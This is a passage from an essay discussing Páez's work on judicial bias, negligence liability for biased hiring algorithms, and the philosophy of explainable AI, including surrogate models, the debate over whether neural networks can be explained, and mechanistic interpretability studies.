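Anchoring is the influence that a number already mentioned has on a later judgment. Páez cites a study of 555 sentences in Galicia, Spain, which found that about 60% followed the prosecution's request to some degree. This is limited evidence of anchoring, because prosecutors and judges apply the same law to the same facts and would often agree anyway. Some evidence suggests that legal training reduces bias. Universidad de los Andes' *Están los jueces y abogados libres de sesgos* describes an experiment that compared criminal judges, criminal lawyers and lay people. The experts' moral judgments seemed less biased, at least in their response to gruesome language, but this does not show whether they would resist anchoring.

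Páez argues that the reasons a judge writes after making a decision need not describe how the judge actually reached it. He is responding to writers who believe that requiring written reasons keeps bias in check. Few techniques have been shown to make people less biased, so he would rather change procedures, such as how witnesses identify suspects or the order in which a court hears testimony.

In his 2025 article, part of the homage to Laudan that he edited with Amalia Amaya, Páez goes further and accuses judicial systems of epistemic negligence, because they have taken no significant measures against these biases even though psychologists have documented them for decades. His argument uses the notion of epistemic risk, the risk of accepting something false. He traces its original form to Hempel, who located it in the final step from evidence to hypothesis. Heather Douglas extended it to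 earlier choices, such as how to collect and classify data. Courts make such choices too. For example, if a legal code defines rape by the use of force, a court may dismiss a true accusation because it found no signs of violence.

Páez asks how individual members of the judiciary can be responsible for a failure of the whole institution. Santa Cruz Cahuata, a Peruvian legal scholar, divides the responsibility between institutions, which have a legal duty to design a system that reduces the risk of bias, and judges, who have a duty of professional ethics to manage their own biases. But nobody is negligent for failing to take a precaution that does not exist, and Páez himself found few remedies that work on judges. His accusation is therefore most convincing against those who could have changed the rules of procedure and did not.

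### Liability for biased hiring algorithms

Páez (2021) had already used the concept of negligence in *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination*, which considers employers who use machine learning to choose whom to hire. Amazon, for example, trained a system on ten years of its employees' résumés, most of them from men, and the system gave lower scores to résumés containing the word "women's". The company corrected this fault but could not be sure there were no others, and abandoned the project.

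US law gives a rejected applicant little help. To prove "disparate treatment", she must show that the employer intended to discriminate, but most bias in hiring models is unintended, and an employer who does intend it can hide it behind a proxy such as a postcode. To claim "disparate impact", she need not show intent. She can show, for instance, that the model selects her group at less than four-fifths the rate of the group it selects most often. If the employer replies that the business needs the practice, she must prove that an equally effective and less discriminatory one was available. This is hard with an opaque model, because nobody can predict what different data or labels would have produced.

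Páez therefore builds on the legal scholar David Oppenheimer's proposal to treat discrimination as negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The employer would be liable for harm it could have foreseen and prevented. Opacity seems to defeat this claim as well, because the errors of a system one cannot explain are hard to foresee. Páez answers that by 2021 there was so much evidence of bias in hiring models that employers should expect it, even without knowing the mechanism. He would therefore shift the burden of proof, so that the applicant would only have to show that the employer took no precautions, and the employer would have to present evidence of its efforts to avoid bias.

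Páez compares untested models with new drugs. Companies seldom publish unsuccessful early trials, so later researchers underestimate the danger of similar molecules. He supports a proposal for "algorithmic transparency reports" on a model's purpose, data, performance and uses, and would add a history of the faults in earlier versions. An employer who ignored the reports on similar models would not be taking reasonable care.

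The legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa would go further and count a failure to audit a hiring system as prima facie evidence of discriminatory intent. Páez thinks this conflicts with the law's move away from strict liability, which requires no fault, and prefers voluntary standards set by an independent certifier. He acknowledges that his own proposal would still need new legislation.

Páez also considers only employers who use their own models. Leaving the liability of vendors open is a large gap, since one of his main examples is HireVue, a firm that scores video interviews for other companies. His claim that most algorithmic hiring practices discriminate is about a base rate, but he supports it with a varied handful of cases, which is less evidence than he had asked of the psychiatrists.

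In their introduction to the Laudan homage, Amaya and Páez say legal epistemologists should examine the AI models used in parole decisions. They warn that judges have cited rulings invented by generative AI and that many legal officials treat large language models as a reliable source of facts. They also expect audio and video deepfakes to cause an unprecedented crisis in the assessment of evidence and force courts to reconsider how much weight many kinds of proof deserve.

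## Understanding in place of explanation in machine learning

Páez returned to AI in 2019 with talks titled "¡Siri, no te entiendo!". The systems he had discussed in 2009 contained readable sentences, but a deep neural network contains only numbers. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes on the result. Training adjusts these weights and biases, the network's parameters, until the outputs fit a large set of examples.

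When a neural network rejects a loan application, the applicant wants to know why. Páez thinks the applicant is in much the same position as a scientist who wants to explain the result of an experiment, except that the scientist has some hope of finding a true explanation.

### The argument of 2019

The argument of *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* has four steps:

1. An explanation must be true (Hempel's factivity condition).
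2. Nobody can find the true causal story of how an opaque model reached a particular decision.
3. People can understand a thing through a representation that is partly false.
4. XAI should therefore aim at understanding, and researchers should judge its methods by how well they provide it.

For the third step, Páez draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls the idealized models of science "felicitous falsehoods". One of his examples is a subway map, which misplaces the tunnels and distorts the distances between stations. These inaccuracies help passengers understand the network better. But the map can be inaccurate only in some ways, because it must still show the right lines, stations and intersections.

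The second step is the most contentious. Páez grants that engineers can truthfully explain a network's general design and purpose. He denies that they can trace a particular success or failure through its hidden layers, because millions of values depend on one another and training involves chance. The argument depends on the complexity, since the appeal to chance is weak. Chance affects which network comes out of training, but the finished network normally gives the same answer to the same input.

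Páez also has practical reasons for aiming at understanding instead of explanation. A physics student can hope to master the best explanations in physics, but nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to become a computer scientist, so a useful account has to suit what they already know. Trust also involves a decision to act on an output, and two people with the same information may decide differently because one of them has more to lose.

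Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter argued that XAI should not focus on simplified models of opaque systems, because these resemble scientific models more than the explanations people give each other. Páez agrees about the resemblance but considers it an advantage. If scientists can understand the climate through models that are not literally true, users may be able to understand a neural network the same way.

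### One decision and the whole model

Researchers in explainable AI usually separate the goal of making a single decision intelligible from that of making the whole model intelligible. Philosophers similarly distinguish understanding why something happened from objectual understanding, a grasp of how the parts of a system depend on one another. Páez argues that understanding why something happened is a local version of objectual understanding.

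Someone who knows only that greenhouse gases cause most global warming knows why the Earth is warming, but cannot say what would happen if all human activity stopped or a volcano as large as Krakatoa erupted. To answer, he would need to know something about how the atmosphere works. Similarly, Páez argues that a person who understands why a model refused a loan can say what it would have done in other circumstances, which requires some grasp of the model.

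Many philosophers would object that understanding why, unlike objectual understanding, requires the truth. Duncan Pritchard's example is a man who thinks vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. He plainly does not understand why it burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say the engineer cannot understand the collapse. However, the engineer knows that Newton's errors are negligible at the scale of a bridge, and users of a simplified model of a neural network often have no such assurance.

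Many popular XAI methods leave the inside of the model alone. LIME, for example, makes small changes to an input and records how the output changes. Páez says that such methods give only functional understanding, a grasp of what a system does without a grasp of how it does it. He thinks this is too little for two main reasons:

- **Shifting data.** A lending model trained while interest rates were low may have learned a pattern that fails when they rise, and its past accuracy gives no warning of this.
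- **Accountability.** If a decision harms someone, the model's past accuracy does not help to determine who is to blame.

Páez makes an exception for cases where little is at stake, such as book and film recommendations. In *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, Knoks and Raleigh go further and would sometimes trust an opaque network on its record alone, for example when it reads standardized scans of a single organ and new inputs are likely to resemble the old ones. The point about accountability also doesn't hold in every case, because Páez's later proposal on hiring would make employers liable for bias they should have expected, even if nobody knew the mechanism behind it.

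The prize-winning manifesto that Páez co-authored, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), is more lenient. It lists 27 open problems, one of which is to find a useful account of understanding. It reports no consensus on whether understanding must rest on true explanations, and suggests that functional understanding may be enough for most users in many situations. Because the manifesto has nineteen authors, it is weak evidence that Páez himself had changed his mind.

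### Testing a surrogate model

The simplified models Páez favours are surrogate models, which he called interpretative models in 2019. He judges them by three criteria: how well the surrogate fits the original model, whether users receive enough information about its limits, and whether the intended users can understand it.

In an invented example, a lender uses an opaque model to decide on loans. Its staff imitate the model with a small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions, and compare the two on 1,000 applicants.

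| Applicants | Number | Same decision from tree and model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| All others | 900 | 885 | 98.3% |
| Total | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |

The tree matches the model well overall but very poorly for the self-employed, who are a tenth of the applicants and account for 45 of the 60 disagreements. It matches the model's decision for 55 of the 100 self-employed applicants, and a coin toss would match about 50. If the lender tells its loan officers only that the tree is "94% faithful", the statement is true but misleads them about self-employed applicants. To meet the second criterion, the lender must also tell them not to use the tree for this group.

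The third criterion conflicts with the first. A loan officer can follow a tree with five questions while the applicant waits. A tree with 200 questions might match the model much better for self-employed applicants, but nobody at the desk could follow it. Páez gives no rule for balancing the two criteria, which he thinks depends on who the users are and how much time they have. He complained in 2019 that researchers had neglected time, and that a large survey of XAI methods included no real experiment on how long people take to understand a surrogate.

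Knoks and Raleigh put Páez among the optimists about XAI, and raise a difficulty for his comparison with science. Economists who build a simplified model choose what to leave out, so they have some idea of when the omission will matter. Nobody knows how a neural network transforms its input, so nobody can say how the surrogate simplifies it. The lender found the problem with its tree because somebody thought to count the self-employed separately. If the tree had failed for people who had recently moved house, the staff might never have looked. But unlike the economists, the staff can run their model on as many imaginary applicants as they like and search for groups where the tree goes wrong.

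Even perfect agreement between the tree and the model would not show that they use the same variables. If income and postcode are correlated in the lender's data, the tree can split on postcode while the model uses income, and the difference will appear only when a rich applicant moves to a poor district. This raises a difficulty for Páez, because researchers often build a surrogate by fitting it to the original model's outputs, the same kind of evidence used in the input-output tests he finds inadequate. The surrogate's advantage is that it provides general rules, which people can inspect and try to refute.

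### The dispute with Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks can be explained. In their view, complexity can make an explanation hard to understand, but cannot stop it from being an explanation. For example, we can explain why a steel ball rolled across a table by saying that someone brought a magnet near it and that magnets attract ferrous metals. If we added the friction of the table, the initial distance and the detailed laws of magnetism, fewer people would understand the explanation, but it would still explain why the ball moved.

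Erasmus and colleagues apply this to a network that sorts mammograms by breast density. To explain why it put an image in a particular class, one lists the numbers that encode the image, the network's architecture and all its weights, and adds the rule that the image goes into the most probable class. The classification then follows deductively, as in Hempel's scheme. Hardly anyone could understand such an explanation, so they leave that problem to interpretation, which they define as turning an explanation into another that people understand better. They also hold that nobody can understand what they cannot explain, whereas Páez wants to separate understanding from explanation.

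In *Axe the X in XAI*, a chapter he circulated as a preprint in 2024, Páez replies to Erasmus and colleagues that their thesis is either trivial or false. He argues that it is trivial if "explanation" means an event's causes, known or unknown, since every event has causes, and false if it means that someone can always describe those causes truthfully. But Erasmus and colleagues had already rejected the trivial reading because people who call for explainable AI are not asking for unknown causes. Their thesis concerns explanations that scientists can state, so the dispute depends on whether Páez can show that nobody can truthfully state one for a neural network.

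Páez argues that nobody can verify the parameters in a neural network's hidden layers. He cites a textbook definition by which a model is identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Neural networks often aren't identifiable, and Páez concludes that nobody can tell which of many equivalent models produced a given output.

This does not follow. Imagine a network with just two parameters, a and b:

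> output = a × b × input

If the output in the training data is always six times the input, the parameters a and b could be 2 and 3, 3 and 2, or 1 and 6, and no amount of further data would determine which. But the trained network stores one particular pair, which anyone who can open the file can read. Páez himself writes in the same chapter that a trained network does not behave randomly, so anyone with the parameters can also repeat the calculation and check that it gives the same output.

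People outside the company often cannot open the file, but that is a separate problem, which Páez describes well. In *Transparencia, explicabilidad y confianza en los sistemas de aprendizaje automático*, Páez (2025) distinguishes the epistemic opacity of systems too complex to follow from the legal opacity of systems whose owners keep them secret. His main example of legal opacity is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Eric Loomis, a defendant, objected that he could not challenge its scientific validity because its workings were secret, and lost in the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. Colombian law also keeps the Sisbén IV algorithm secret, which estimates people's incomes to decide who qualifies for social programmes. Páez finds this secrecy somewhat more justified, since applicants supply much of the data themselves and some have cheated.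 In the same chapter, he repeats the claim that parameters cannot be verified and treats it as a point about epistemic opacity, although it is true mainly of people to whom the owner denies access.

His argument about meaning is better. Even if we can see every weight, it is unclear how the weights relate to features of the input such as an applicant's income or the edge of a tumour. In a neural network, unlike a linear system, the effect of changing one input depends on all the others. But Erasmus and colleagues can accept this, since they never claimed that a list of weights is easy to understand.

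Páez's stronger argument uses Hempel's own rules, which required laws to be general and did not count a mere conjunction of particular facts as a law. Páez argues that a list of weights is such a conjunction, and that there is nothing general in a trained model. *How can we trust opaque systems?*, a 2025 paper on robust explanations in XAI, also questions whether a network instantiates a law. Yet earlier in his chapter Páez says that a model covers infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs and is in that respect "akin to a law of nature". He needs that comparison to argue that Hempel's scheme, which explains single events, cannot explain a whole model. He can keep both claims only by saying that a network is general in the inputs it covers but remains one particular artefact, which is probably enough to disqualify it as a law under Hempel's definition. Even so, the result has limited significance,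 because Páez himself notes that philosophers now regard Hempel's schemes as being of only historical interest.

### Taking networks apart

Erasmus and colleagues also hold that one can explain a network as a mechanism, a set of parts whose organized activities produce a result. Páez answers that this is only an analogy, because a network is a mathematical object in which nothing physical passes from one unit to the next. The computer's circuits do contain real causes, but he sees no way to match them to the mathematical operations.

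In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) defends the mechanical view. He argues that something is a computing mechanism because of how its parts are organized and what they do, whatever it is made of. He supports this with two experiments from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a trained network do.

In the first, published in 2021, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied how an image classifier detects curves. They sorted the neurons in its first five layers into families and traced the connections between them. They found that early units respond to simple patterns, later ones combine these into lines, and still later ones combine lines into curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this scheme, and their artificial curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones.

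In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers looked for recurring patterns of activity across neurons and found more than 4,000. Some corresponded to DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text. A human judge who did not know which were which found the patterns much easier to interpret than the neurons. The researchers could also change the model's behaviour in predictable ways by activating the patterns.

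Both experiments connect a network's internal numbers with features that people recognize, a connection Páez considered impossible to make sense of. The hand-built curve detector is especially strong evidence, because a mistaken account of the parts would probably not have produced a working copy. But it covers only one ability of one network, and knowing how a model detects curves does not explain why it rejected a particular applicant. Rabiza acknowledges that some features may be too abstract for people to grasp, and that users without technical training may gain little from this kind of explanation. Páez's question about intelligibility would remain for a loan officer even if researchers analyzed the whole network.

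### Understanding as successful use

Páez's account of understanding, in the second half of the chapter, follows the philosophers of science Henk de Regt, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who look at what people can do with their knowledge. Someone who understands a system can say what would happen if things were different. She may also be able to repair it, improve it, profit from it or game it. Páez thinks she must not only succeed but also see what the parts are and how they depend on one another, well enough to use that knowledge.

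This lets researchers test for understanding. A loan officer who relies on the lender's tree can predict what the model will do with most applicants but is close to guessing about the self-employed, so on this account she understands the model only for the first group. Páez says that such an account can do without factivity, because a surrogate need only be "true enough" for the purpose. Her predictions about the model must still be correct.

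Páez prefers surrogates to counterfactual methods, which produce statements such as "you would have received the loan if you had earned 300 euros more". From such a statement, the applicant learns how to change the result but not why the change would work. Slightly different inputs can also produce very different advice, and there is no principled way to decide which imaginary applicant is closest to the real one. Many of these methods change one variable and hold the rest fixed, although a person who earns more may also work longer hours or have changed jobs.

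He also cites experiments, which support him only in part. In a study by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues, people who saw only counterfactuals did no better than people who saw no explanation. Those who saw rules were better at identifying the factor behind the system's advice, but no better at predicting its advice in new situations. Prediction matters most in Páez's account, so the rules also failed by his standard. An older study by Brian Lim and colleagues supports him more, because rules taken from decision trees produced more understanding and trust than counterfactuals did. A survey that Páez quotes found user studies in only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations.

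Páez's examples of good surrogates include the short lists of if-then rules that Benjamin Letham, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues built to predict the risk of a stroke. The lists predict about as well as some opaque methods. The researchers mined the rules from the data, so the lists are predictive models themselves and do not have to imitate another model. A hospital with such a list may not need an opaque model at all. Rudin has argued that people should use only transparent models for decisions with serious consequences. Páez objects that the most accurate systems are also the most opaque, and that giving up accuracy could harm the people affected. The stroke lists suggest that the loss of accuracy is sometimes small.

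By 2025 he was also more critical of surrogates. Changing a question near the top of a decision tree can alter everything below it, and a surrogate that stays close to the original model may be too complicated for a layperson. He still thinks surrogates may be the best tool available for most users, but he now says they provide correlations that researchers can test for causes.

Páez wants to replace the name "explainable AI" with "understandable AI" because he doubts that anyone will find a definition of explanation that fits everything the field produces. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) similarly complains that researchers pursue incompatible goals under one label. But a short public note credited to Páez and the firm Quantil, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), uses the old name and describes the goal as explaining a model's logic to anyone its decisions have affected.

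Páez also does not promise that understanding will make people trust AI. In the 2025 chapter, he notes that 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI mention transparency, and that many policy documents assume it creates trust. The evidence he reviews is mixed, and in some cases explanations reduced trust. Reduced trust need not be a failure, since a loan officer who learns how badly the tree fits self-employed applicants ought to trust it less. Páez limits the chapter to systems that classify and predict, and says transparency in generative AI requires a different approach.
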